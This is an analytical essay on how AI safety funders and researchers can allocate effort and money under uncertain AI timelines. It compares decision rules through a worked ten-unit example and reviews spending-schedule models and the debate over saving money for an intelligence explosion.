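The figures in this paragraph are invented. Flexible capacity loses 80% of its value in a short window, because nobody can use it well in time. Its value doubles in a long window, when people can see what is needed and buy AI labour to do it. Fixed work loses value as the window gets longer, because more of it goes out of date.

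The value of readiness is its square root, so doubling readiness raises its value by only 41%. Since *y* is 10 − *x*, readiness is 2 + 0.8*x* in a short window, 10 − 0.2*x* in a medium one and 20 − 1.5*x* in a long one.

**Expected value.** This rule picks the mix with the highest average value, weighted by probability. Let the probabilities of a short, medium and long window be 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Moving one unit from flexible to fixed adds 0.8 to readiness in a short window but costs 0.2 in a medium one and 1.5 in a long one. The foundation should keep moving units until the expected gain equals the expected loss:

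0.3 × 0.8/√(2 + 0.8*x*) = 0.4 × 0.2/√(10 − 0.2*x*) + 0.3 × 1.5/√(20 − 1.5*x*)

The solution is an *x* of about 1.6.

**Minimax regret.** Regret is the gap between what a choice achieves in a scenario and the best that could have been achieved in it. This rule picks the mix whose largest regret is smallest. The best value is √10, or 3.16, in a short window (all fixed) and √20, or 4.47, in a long one (all flexible). More fixed work reduces regret in short windows and increases it in long ones, so the largest regret is smallest where the two are equal:

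3.16 − √(2 + 0.8*x*) = 4.47 − √(20 − 1.5*x*)

This gives an *x* of about 4.4, with a regret of 0.81 at both extremes and only 0.14 in a medium window.

The **maximin** rule picks the mix with the best worst case. The worst case is a short window when *x* is small and a long one when *x* is large. The two are equally bad when 2 + 0.8*x* = 20 − 1.5*x*, which gives an *x* of about 7.8.

The table compares these mixes with the two extremes. The last column uses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

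| Fixed units | Short | Medium | Long | Largest regret | Expected value, first forecast | Expected value, second forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 4.47 | 1.75 | 3.03 | 2.24 |
| 1.6 | 1.81 | 3.11 | 4.20 | 1.35 | 3.05 | 2.44 |
| 4.4 | 2.35 | 3.02 | 3.66 | 0.81 | 3.01 | 2.68 |
| 7.8 | 2.87 | 2.91 | 2.88 | 1.59 | 2.89 | 2.88 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 2.83 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.75 | 2.97 |

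Under the second forecast, the expected-value rule puts all ten units into fixed work, up from 1.6, because even the last unit moved there gains more in short windows than it loses in the others. The other two rules do not use probabilities, so their answers stay the same.

The jump makes little difference under the first forecast, where the minimax-regret mix loses only about 1% of the best expected value and the maximin mix about 5%. A wrong choice can lead to a larger loss under the second forecast, where a foundation that chose 1.6 fixed units would lose 18%. If the trustees can't decide between the forecasts, they could choose seven fixed units and lose about 4% under either.

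### What each rule assumes

The expected-value rule needs a probability for each window and a scale for comparing gains in one window with losses in another. The rule gives a mixture here only because the scale sets value equal to the square root of readiness, so returns diminish. If value were equal to readiness itself, the best choice would be all flexible under the first forecast and all fixed under the second.

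Minimax regret depends on the scale but not on the probabilities. Without the square root, its answer would be 3.5 fixed units instead of 4.4. It also depends on which options are available, because regret compares a choice with the best alternative. If somebody invents a much better way to use a long window, every existing mix will have more regret in that window, and the rule may then switch from one existing mix to another.

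Maximin requires the least information. The planner only has to rank outcomes from worst to best, so the best choice is 7.8 fixed units with or without the square root. But maximin ignores everything except the worst case. Moving from 4.4 fixed units to 7.8 raises the outcome by 0.52 in a short window and lowers it by 0.78 in a long one, and a planner using maximin would make that move even if a short window were very unlikely. Maximin is easiest to defend when all outcomes above some minimum are about equally good, as might be true of a plan for preventing a single catastrophe.

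Neither of the last two rules uses forecasts. Even if all the trustees agreed that a short window had a 95% chance, both rules would still give the same mix. They suit a planner who has almost no idea of the probabilities, but the forecasts for AI are more informative than that.

### Robust decision-making

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed another approach, called robust decision-making, around the turn of the millennium. Analysts use it to look for plans that do acceptably well across many possible futures, and they improve the plans as they go. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as running the usual analysis backwards. Analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails, rather than agreeing on a forecast and then finding the best plan for it.

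The process has four steps, which the planners repeat until they are satisfied:

1. The people involved agree on their goals, the plans they are considering and the things they are uncertain about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to test each plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different set of assumptions.
3. They search the results statistically for the few conditions that separate a plan's failures from its successes.
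4. The planners compare the trade-offs between plans, and revise a plan to deal with its weaknesses.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California, was one of the first users. Its 2005 plan relied on large increases in groundwater and recycled water and did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures and said it failed wherever the total cost, including shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. The plan failed in 120 of them.

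The search then showed that costs were high when three conditions occurred together: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, less of the rain soaked into the region's aquifers, and climate change reduced imported water by more than expected. If any one of these was missing, the plan did reasonably well. The managers could then prepare for this specific combination rather than for climate change in general.

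Keeping the plan's early actions but adding regular reviews and corrections cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also included more recycling and more storage of surplus water early on, and that version failed in 25. A plan with every early improvement on the list would have failed in almost none but would have been harder to carry out.

These failures occurred in a model, and nobody yet knows how the plan will turn out over its full 25 years. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) likewise point out in *Tough enough?* that people use the method for decisions whose effects take decades to appear, so there is little evidence that it leads to better long-run results than other methods.

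The ten-unit example shows how revision can help. Suppose the trustees agree that a value of 2.5 would be good enough, which takes a readiness of 6.25. The minimax-regret mix of 4.4 fixed units and 5.6 flexible ones reaches that value in medium and long windows but only 2.35 in a short one. To find out why, the analysts vary how much a flexible unit is worth in a short window. The mix falls short whenever a flexible unit is worth less than about 0.33, and the original assumption was 0.2.

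The weakness is therefore that the reserve is slow to use. The trustees could do more fixed work, or they could spend one unit on draft contracts and trained staff to make the reserve quicker to use. Suppose this raises the value of a flexible unit in a short window from 0.2 to 0.6. With 2.2 units of fixed work and 6.8 of flexible capacity, the plan is worth 2.51 in a short window, 2.93 in a medium one and 3.83 in a long one.

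The revised plan meets the goal in all three windows. Its expected value under the first forecast is 3.07 and its largest regret is 0.66, both better than those of any mix in the table. Its worst case, however, is still below the 2.87 of the mix selected by maximin. A planner could not have found the revised plan by applying the three rules, because they only compare options the planner has already listed.

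The trustees should test the revised plan too. If the contracts and training raise the short-window figure only to 0.4, the plan's value in a short window drops to 2.22, which misses the goal. Raising the fixed part to 4.5 units would fix this but reduce the value in a long window from 3.83 to 3.35. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how sure the trustees are that their preparations will work.

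### Do the scenarios hide probabilities?

A planner who uses these methods still has to decide which scenarios to include, and critics argue that this choice implicitly assigns probabilities, an objection Mogensen and Thorstad examine in detail. A robust plan is supposed to do well in more futures than its rivals, or over a wider range of them, so the planner needs a way to measure "more". Counting futures gives each one the same weight, as if all were equally likely. An analyst who tests a plan in six versions of a short window and three of a long one has in effect treated short windows as twice as probable as long ones.

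Planners can try to avoid this by counting the forecasts under which a plan has an acceptable expected value, instead of counting futures. But if they give each forecast a probability of being right, the forecasts combine into one. A trustee who gives equal weight to the two forecasts in the example believes, in effect, that the probabilities are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2. The expected-value rule then recommends about 7.6 fixed units, and the uncertainty about which forecast is right makes no further difference.

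Adding a second copy of a scenario doesn't change what minimax regret or maximin recommends, but adding or removing an extreme scenario can. If the planner rules out the long window, both rules recommend eight fixed units. If the planner instead keeps the long window and adds a very short one, in which fixed work is worth half as much as in a short window and flexible capacity is worth nothing, maximin's recommendation rises from 7.8 fixed units to all ten. Minimax regret still recommends 4.4, because even the best mix achieves little in so short a window, which keeps the regret for every mix small.

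We can also work out which probabilities would justify each rule's choice. If the chance of a medium window stays at 40% and the rest is divided between short and long, the expected-value rule recommends all flexible capacity when the chance of a short window is below about 25%, and all fixed work when it is above about 47%. It makes the same choice as minimax regret at 36% and the same choice as maximin at 43%. A planner who follows maximin while claiming to have no view about probabilities therefore acts as if short windows were about two and a half times as likely as long ones.

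Mogensen and Thorstad suggest in reply that the evidence may be so poor that no single forecast is the correct one, even for a perfectly rational person. In that case the forecasts are not competing hypotheses of which one is true, and a measure of how many of them favour a plan is not a probability. They are unsure how persuasive this reply is. Advocates of robust decision-making often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that a correct set exists. Mogensen and Thorstad think the objection is harder to escape in most of these advocates' studies, which count futures rather than forecasts, because exactly one future will happen.

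A more practical reply is that the method leaves fewer probabilities to estimate. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, argues that the method's main contribution is to help people set up a decision, by working out which options to consider and which differences between futures matter. In one of his examples, a study of Boston's water supply, the analysts began with the existing reservoirs and a target of meeting demand in full with 95% reliability, then worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the system miss it. The scientists then needed to estimate only the chance that the climate would be too dry to meet the target, instead of forecasting it in detail.

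A foundation could do the same. Its trustees could ask how likely it is that the window will be too short for them to get a third of the usual value from their reserve, instead of arguing about the whole distribution of window lengths. They may still disagree, but it would be about a single number, and everyone can see why that number matters.

Ordinary forecasts also contain hidden assumptions. In 2007, as the US Congress debated renewing a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues report that both assumed Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack if there were no guarantee. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found this was one of the two that mattered most. With almost any other assumption about compensation, the guarantee saved taxpayers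 money.

The objection is correct that these methods still require someone to judge what is likely, but they can show which judgement a decision depends on. It makes sense for a foundation that has already seen several published forecasts to use them, check how much each plan loses if a forecast is wrong, and keep minimax regret as a secondary test.

Planners also have a reason to prefer plans that are good enough in many futures over plans that are best in many. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the choice to an election in which each forecast has a vote. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a combination of taxes and subsidies to a tax alone. If two similar versions of the combination are on the ballot, they may get 30% each and lose to the tax with 40%. Letting voters approve every option they find acceptable mostly avoids this problem. For the same reason, a planner comparing several similar mixed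 plans with one extreme plan should not simply count how often each comes first.

### Principles from a 2026 review

RAND returned to planning without a reliable forecast in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The review examines surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power, and concludes that none has a track record of forecasting AGI, because AGI has not yet arrived.

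Sarma and colleagues discuss a common argument for planning around early dates. If AGI comes early and nobody is ready, the harm could be severe, whereas if it comes late, the only loss is some investment made too soon. This is close to a minimax-regret argument. They reply that preparing too early has larger downsides than it seems, because the money could have gone to present problems and badly designed rules can hold back useful research. These downsides are spread out and hard to count. Taken to extremes, the argument would also justify almost any amount of spending on precautions.

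They propose four principles:

- Treat the shift towards earlier forecasts as a real signal, because several different methods show it.
- Don't wait for experts to agree, since the disagreement may last until events settle it.
- Give priority to investments that are useful in many scenarios, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems.
- Match the timing of each response to its subject.

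Security measures should respond, before release, to what AI systems have been shown to do, and should assume the earlier plausible dates. Support for research and training should continue whatever the forecasts say, because stopping and starting is expensive. Governments can wait for visible effects before spending heavily on displaced workers, but they have to build unemployment insurance and retraining systems years in advance.

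These principles do not determine how much to spend. A testing team that is useful in every scenario may be a worse investment than a specialised tool that is extremely valuable in only one. Sarma and colleagues also concede that many of the preparations they describe may not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right, and they recommend starting at once with whatever people can do quickly.

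### Which windows deserve more weight

So far the example has weighted value equally in short and long windows. Many writers on AI safety think the same effort achieves more in some scenarios than in others, which they call a difference in leverage. A planner should multiply each scenario's probability by its leverage before comparing plans.

Most of this debate is about when transformative AI arrives rather than how long the window lasts. An early window is likely to be short, but a planner should check how closely arrival time and window length are correlated before treating a weight on early arrival as a weight on short windows.

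*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), an early attempt at the calculation, compares safety work for AI that arrives within twenty years with work for AI that arrives in the fifty years after that. Cotton-Barratt argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work done, so an extra unit of work is worth less the more work others will do.

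The first model covers the direct value of the work. It multiplies three ratios:

value of early work / value of later work = probability ratio × relevance ratio × crowding ratio

The probability ratio is the probability of early arrival divided by that of late arrival. The relevance ratio is how well today's researchers can aim their work at the early case compared with the late one. The crowding ratio is the total work the late case will receive divided by the total for the early case. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios. Their product is 3.3, so by these estimates an extra unit of work on early scenarios was worth about three times as much as one on late scenarios, even though early arrival was much less likely.

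The second model assumes that work attracts more work. If each field grows exponentially, adding 1% to the total work done so far will leave the total 1% higher when people need the answer, and the value of that 1% does not depend on when that is. A unit of work adds a larger percentage to the smaller field, so this model replaces the crowding ratio with the ratio of work already done, which has a median estimate of 3. The result is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes later work about one and a half times as valuable.

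Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. The estimates behind the medians also varied widely. Combining the lowest estimates for every ratio gives 0.12 in the first model, and combining the highest gives 153. All but one of the ratios had only five estimates. The safest conclusion is Cotton-Barratt's own, that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude better than the other, so an unusually good opportunity on one side can be better than a typical one on the other.

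The probability ratio is also out of date. In 2015, "early" meant before 2035, and most of the dates in the AI Futures Project's forecasts now fall within that period. If early and late arrival were equally likely and the other ratios had not changed, the models would give 15 and 3, both favouring early scenarios. But the other ratios have surely changed, because many more people now work on the early problem.

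A more recent calculation also favours early scenarios. The forum post *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) starts from when the most important decisions about AI will happen, rather than when AI reaches some level of ability. It takes its rough figures from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put 15% of the importance before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and 40% later. The post multiplies the first share by three, because fewer people are working on the problem and the relevant companies and leaders are easier to identify, and divides the last by three. After rescaling, 44% of the weight falls before 2029.

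The post applies these weights to a two-year master's degree, starting in January 2027, that makes somebody 40% more effective in each year until 2036. Without the adjustment for leverage, the degree is slightly better. The student misses the 15% but gets 1.4 × 45 = 63, compared with 60 for starting work at once. With the adjustment, the degree yields about 61 and starting work about 87. The decision therefore depends on the factor of three, which came from answers to a somewhat different question in an internal survey. The author says this factor may be totally wrong.

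In the ten-unit example, if value in a short window counts three times as much as value in the others, the best mix under the first forecast rises from 1.6 fixed units to almost ten. Disagreement about leverage can therefore affect a budget as much as disagreement about dates.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues against using a single factor for everybody. It compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It also distinguishes reducing the risk that AI takes over from making the future better if AI does not take over, for example by preventing a small group from seizing power.

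The value of work on the first goal is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The two authors roughly estimate that such a future would be 30 to 50% better in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because extreme concentration of power is less likely. Assuming the two scenarios are equally likely, concentrating on 2027 therefore makes sense only for someone who can reduce the risk by at least 30 to 50% more there than in 2035.

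Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policy specialists meet this condition, because they can start immediately and few others can. Funders probably don't meet it. If time is short, there are too few good projects and trained people to absorb tens of billions of dollars. With more time, funders can expand gradually, and they are more likely to have a long period in which they can pay for AI labour. The community of people and donors behind this work has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At that rate, it would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035.

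For the second goal, Forethought tentatively favours scenarios of ten years or more, because humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover in them, which makes the work more likely to matter. But both authors say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made the future look best in the earliest scenario. Their more robust conclusion is that how much weight someone should give each scenario depends on what they have to offer and what they are trying to achieve.

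How likely someone thinks a catastrophe is also affects which window lengths they focus on. Delaney notes in *What timelines to act on* (2026) that people who think a catastrophe is unlikely may expect most of the danger to come from AI arriving unusually early, and so concentrate on that case. People who think a catastrophe is very likely may see the best chances of success if AI arrives late, and so work on making use of the extra time.

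Delaney also makes a real-options argument that starting with early scenarios keeps more choices available. People who prepare for an early window have time to change their plans if AI turns out to be further off, but people who prepare for a late window have no time to change if it opens early.

The exception is work whose steps must happen one after another over many years, such as building a community or negotiating some kinds of treaty. Postponing the start of such work is the irreversible choice.

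### A hedged field and a hedged individual

Ord responds to the dispute by proposing to divide the work among people. In his Forethought essay, he recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge more against early transformative AI by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. He thinks AI safety specialists already do this, and may have gone beyond hedging to betting on early arrival. He isn't sure, because it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

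He worries that the specialists will neglect research fields, organisations and careers that take five years or more to produce results. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for the chance that AI arrives first.

According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord wants somebody to be working on each plausible period, but does not think each person has to cover all of them. People who can achieve something now should carry on, and people with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade should not give it up.

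Suppose a field has ten researchers. If four do only fixed work and six keep themselves available for the window, the field is reasonably prepared for a window of any length, but each researcher is badly exposed. Most of the four's work could be obsolete in a long window, and the six may achieve little in a short one. All ten could hedge individually by splitting their time 40/60 instead. But if switching between the two kinds of work reduced everyone's output by a fifth, the field would be 20% less ready in every window and no better protected against any of them.

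An additional researcher's best choice depends on what the others are already doing. Under the first forecast, if eight of the ten do fixed work, a newcomer adds 0.18 by staying flexible and 0.13 by doing fixed work. If all ten are flexible, a newcomer adds 0.15 by staying flexible and 0.16 by doing fixed work. Two newcomers with the same forecast and skills should therefore choose differently if one joins the first group and the other joins the second.

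This also explains why Ord lists minimising regret among the common mistakes. He means the feeling of having wasted years on a project that AI made obsolete, which can put people off long projects that were good bets. Cotton-Barratt described a similar feeling that instead discourages preparing for an early date, since people who do so will probably look foolish when the date passes. Minimax regret, by contrast, compares outcomes, and is more reasonable for a government that gets one attempt than for one researcher among hundreds.

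A small funder, like a researcher, can specialise if others cover the rest. A funder that supplies most of a field's money can't rely on others to balance its choices, so it has to hedge its own budget. Both kinds of funder need to know how the field currently divides its effort. Ord suspects that specialists do too little long-term work, while tlevin doubts that the present division is far from the one the leverage weights imply. Neither had a count of who is working on what, and a survey of the main organisations would cost very little compared with the budgets it could inform.

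## Deciding how much money to hold back for the window

Money is the easiest preparation to redirect. A funder can put off almost every decision about it except how much to spend this year.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculated the best spending schedule with optimal control, the mathematics of choosing a whole path over time rather than a single number. Their imaginary funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk and divides it each year between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. Three stocks change as a result:

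- Money grows with investment returns and shrinks with spending.
- Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Its growth is proportional to annual spending raised to the power 0.3, and about 3% of it goes out of date each year.
- Influence grows with annual spending raised to the power 0.2. Without upkeep, half of it disappears in a little under three years, and it becomes more expensive as more people compete for it.

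The low powers represent diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research spending makes research grow only 23% faster, because 2^0.3 is 1.23. Doubling spending on influence adds 15%.

Research and influence together make up preparedness, *S*, and each can partly replace the other. If AGI arrives when preparedness is *S*, the chance that it goes well is

1 / (1 + exp(−*l* × (*S* − *S*₀)))

where *S*₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance and *l* sets how steeply the chance rises. The curve is S-shaped, so extra preparedness achieves little at first, then a great deal, then little again. The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive. A computer therefore averages the chance of success over all the possible years, weighted by their probabilities and a 2% annual discount for other catastrophes, and searches for the schedule with the highest average.

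The table gives the approximate results for 2022 to 2030 as the share of capital to spend each year. Cook and Corlouer estimated that AI safety funders were then spending at most 3%.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near and slower spending if it is far off, probably because of the S-shaped curve. A funder with a hard problem and decades to go is on the flat lower part of the curve, where small sums achieve little. That funder can save until there is enough money to reach the steep part, but a funder with eight years can't wait that long.

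The best schedule did 2% to 39% better than spending a constant 4% a year, depending on the difficulty and the date. Cook later replaced the single guesses for nearly all the inputs with ranges. The best constant rate was then 4 to 6% a year, close to the bottom of the table. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards.

### What a fire alarm is worth

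The model can also include a "fire alarm", an event that reveals exactly when AGI will arrive. Such an alarm resembles the opening of a window that everyone recognises at once. If the funder can spend a tenth of the remaining money in the six months after the alarm, the expected chance of success is 36% higher than with no alarm. If the funder can spend a fifth of it over a year, the expected chance is 56% higher.

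Cook and Corlouer thought the funder could spend only part of the money, because it might suspect a false alarm, some of the capital would be hard to sell, and transactions take time. Their central guess was that the funder could spend a tenth, with a range from 1% to 50%.

They also expected that doubling the research budget after an alarm would produce only 3.5% more research, partly because the most useful work might have to happen in highly secure laboratories. With these assumptions, the prospect of an alarm was a reason to spend more beforehand, perhaps because they also assumed that earlier research makes late research more productive. In the later calculation with ranges, Cook gave money the same returns after the alarm as before it, and thought that removing the alarm would then raise the best spending rate. So the prospect of an alarm can be a reason to spend or to save, depending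 on what money can buy after the alarm.

The 36% and 56% are among the least reliable results because they depend on the unit of money. A reader of the post noticed that the model represents poorer returns after the alarm with a smaller exponent, which for research is 0.05 instead of 0.3. If research spending is $400 million a year, the same money buys less than a quarter as much research after the alarm when measured in millions (400^0.3 is 6.0 and 400^0.05 is 1.3), but more when measured in billions (0.4^0.3 is 0.76 and 0.4^0.05 is 0.96). Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, and that the calculations used millions, which at least makes late spending worse, as intended. The reader thought the general approach was sound for someone who controls the whole budget, but that the mistakes made the numerical conclusions unreliable.

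Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was its treatment of research by outsiders. They assumed that spending cannot delay AGI and that returns diminish at the same rate every year. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook spent at least five minutes, "sometimes no more", thinking about each.

### A simpler model with lower rates

Michael Dickens built a model in which money is the only resource and a funder decides once a decade how much of it to spend on safety research. In the model, AGI is safe if total research has passed an unknown threshold by the time it arrives, and otherwise everyone dies. With a median arrival date of about 2050, the best spending rate peaks at 3% a year. With a median ten years away, it is 5% a year for the first decade and 1 to 2% after that. With a median a century away, the funder spends nothing for the first fifty years.

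Both models imply that a funder who expects AGI sooner should generally spend faster, but Dickens's spending rates never exceed 5%. Much of the difference probably comes from how the models value leftover money. In Dickens's model, it can still do good after a safe AGI arrives, while in Cook and Corlouer's it has no value. In an earlier version of Dickens's model that also gave leftover money no value, the funder spent a much larger share each decade and sometimes all of it. Dickens also assumed that money turns into research instantly at any scale, so a late rush wastes nothing, whereas it wastes a great deal in Cook and Corlouer's model.

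### How the funding has changed since 2022

Cook and Corlouer started their funder with $4 billion. They derived this figure from the roughly $32 billion held by donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources where they do the most good. More than half of the $32 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt the month after they published.

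By 2026, informal estimates of the money available for AI safety ran from about $40 billion to almost $100 billion, most of it in Anthropic shares, while AI safety non-profits were spending about $1 billion a year. Cook and Corlouer had tested a funder with ten times the starting capital. The expected chance of success rose from 32% to 67%, so each additional dollar raised it, on average, about a seventh as much as each dollar of the first $4 billion. The richer funder also spent a much higher share each year, because it could reach the steep part of the curve.

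### MacAskill's case for saving

In July 2026 the philosopher Will MacAskill argued that large donors should invest most of their money now and spend it during the intelligence explosion, the period when AI improves itself very rapidly. He made the case to Tom Davidson in the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* One reason is that a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect savings to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, because markets do not seem to have priced it in.

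The other main reason to hold money back is AI labour. An organisation that wants to grow today has to hire and train people, which limits how much money it can use well. If AI systems can fully replace those people, a donor could pay for thousands of additional researchers almost at once and direct them to neglected subjects such as biological defence, information security or the study of how AI models work internally. Prices will also shift when AI makes intellectual work cheap, and donors who adapt faster than large institutions may find "crazy philanthropic bargains", in the words of the episode's summary.

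This contradicts Cook and Corlouer's assumption that money buys little research after an alarm. They wrote in 2022, when humans would have done most last-minute research, but they suggested a higher return for anyone who expected to have highly capable AI tools during the alarm.

MacAskill does not treat the arrival of AGI as a deadline for spending, so some of the spending he has in mind could come after the window for safety work has closed. There may still be time then to influence who holds power or how people use outer space.

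He had doubts about his own case. New donors could crowd out the opportunities, a richer world might offer worse ones, and spending too much could attract grifters or distort the field. He also worried that the argument might fail if learning to give money away well takes sequential real-world experience that AI thinking can't speed up, which is close to the limit Ord called serial depth.

Forethought presented all this as early-stage research. *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), an October Forethought episode with MacAskill and Mia Taylor, again discussed buying AI labour and added that wealthy donors should consider handing much of their giving to others. In late November, none of the dozen newest papers listed in Forethought's *Our research* was a finished version of the argument.

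### The reply from Manifund

In a draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N (2026), writing for the funding platform Manifund in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, replied that the figure should be more like 30 to 50%. Spread evenly from August 2026, MacAskill's estimate comes to about 1.5% a year and Manifund's to 9 to 15%. Manifund's annual rate is within the 5 to 35% that Cook and Corlouer recommended, while MacAskill's is well below that range.

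The reply's first objection is that other donors' money will grow too. People who expect an intelligence explosion mostly hold AI shares already, and many have promised to give the proceeds away. A donor whose $1 billion is half of this year's philanthropic funding could wait until it grows to $10 billion. But if others are giving $1 trillion a year by then, the donor's share will have fallen from half to about 1%.

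The second objection is that people may have little influence left by then. Carol N says that giving hundreds of billions of dollars to more advanced AI to solve alignment looks like letting AI take over. Current AI can already do many tasks, so donors could expand its use for good purposes while people still have some control over it.

Organisations also need calendar time to work out what to do, build trust among their staff and earn legitimacy with outsiders. Giving money now starts that process and lets donors see later what worked. A commenter on the reply added that some physical work has long lead times too, such as growing crops in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories.

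Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in another comment, was much harsher. He argued that by the time the savings are available, either the struggle will already be lost or funding will be abundant and the best opportunities will be gone. He also objected that investing in AI may speed up the problem, though he accepted that donors could hedge between different futures.

Part of the disagreement is about goals. Carol N pointed out that MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ so much in value that aiming for the best of them matters more than preventing extinction. Someone with that view loses less by missing the window for safety work, and may see more clearly what to fund once the explosion has begun.

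The two sides are closer to agreeing about a third option, which is to spend now on things that will let a donor give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. MacAskill distinguished this from ordinary donations and investment, and thought it would often look best. Carol N partly agreed, but thought ordinary donations have much the same effect because they create organisations that can use more money later.

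### A break-even test

A donor can compare a dollar spent now with a dollar saved by multiplying three numbers. Saving is better if

growth × chance the money is still usable × relative effectiveness > 1

Relative effectiveness is how much good a dollar does in the window compared with a dollar spent today. Suppose savings grow tenfold and there is a 30% chance that the donor can still use them. If a dollar in the window is 0.2 times as effective as a dollar now, the product of growth, probability and relative effectiveness is 0.6, and the donor should spend now. If it is 0.5 times as effective, the product is 1.5 and the donor should save. The break-even effectiveness is one third.

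The chance that the money is still usable depends mostly on the hazard rate of the window closing. At Ord's rate of 0.045 a year, the window has an 87% chance of not closing within three years. At the AI Futures Project's November range of 0.4 to 0.9, that chance is between 30% and 7%. With an effectiveness of 0.5, savings would have to grow over the three years by a factor of 2.3 at Ord's rate, 6.6 at a rate of 0.4, and 30 at a rate of 0.9 to match spending the money now.

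The donor's own aims can also change. If a foundation's trustees had a 10% chance each year of losing interest in AI safety, the chance of using the money well would drop by more than a quarter in three years. One remedy MacAskill discussed is to give the money irrevocably to an independent foundation bound by a constitution. This commits the donor to a purpose but leaves the choice of projects open.

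Multiplying three averages can give the wrong answer, because fast AI progress would raise the value of AI shares and shorten the time to use them. Take two equally likely scenarios. In one, savings grow 19-fold but there is only a 10% chance of using them. In the other, savings don't grow and there is a 50% chance of using them. Average growth is then tenfold and the average chance is 30%, as before. But growth times chance is 1.9 in the first scenario and 0.5 in the second, which averages 1.2 instead of 3. With an effectiveness of 0.5, the result is 0.6, so the donor should spend, even though the separate averages seemed to favor saving.

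The test applies to the next dollar, which helps explain why MacAskill thought the case for waiting was much weaker for small donors. Someone with $10,000 can fund one of the best projects available today, so a dollar saved for the window looks less effective. Someone with $10 billion would soon run out of such projects. MacAskill estimated that good opportunities could use perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Beyond that, each extra dollar spent today does less good, so the relative effectiveness of saving rises. A large donor should therefore keep spending until the product for the next dollar reaches 1, and save the rest.

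### How other donors' money enters the test

Crowding lowers the effectiveness of money in the window. A simple way to include it is

relative effectiveness = *q* / *c*^*k*

Here *c* is the factor by which total donor spending on the same work will grow, *k* is how fast returns diminish, and *q* is a dollar's relative effectiveness if total spending stayed the same. AI labour would raise *q* and a loss of human influence would lower it. The table shows the break-even test results for tenfold growth, a 30% chance of using the money and a *q* of 1.

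| *k* | Total spending unchanged | Total spending up tenfold | Total spending up a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

Manifund's argument about shares corresponds to a *k* of 1. In that case, if everyone waits and everyone's savings grow by the same factor, the growth cancels out. Cook and Corlouer's figure for research before an alarm implies a *k* of 0.7, and saving still loses if total spending rises tenfold. MacAskill's argument implies that *k* will be close to zero, because AI labour is easy to buy in large quantities, and that *q* will be high. A *q* of 5 would raise the 0.60 in the table to 3.0. Nobody has measured *k* or *q*, and most of the dispute depends on them.

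A very large amount of money might arrive. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued Anthropic's charitable commitments at about $144 billion a few days after the company sold shares to the public in November 2026. That total consists of a company fund, shares that employees have pledged and the company's matching contributions. Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. Olson (2026) notes in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that a foundation also holds 26% of OpenAI, worth about $130 billion.

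Much of this money may never reach AI safety. Olson reported that Anthropic would keep doing its safety research in-house, and that it had named work on AI's effects on jobs as one possible use of the fund. The company has published no timetable for distributing the fund. The founders' pledges are not legally binding, so a charity that plans around them holds no option on the money.

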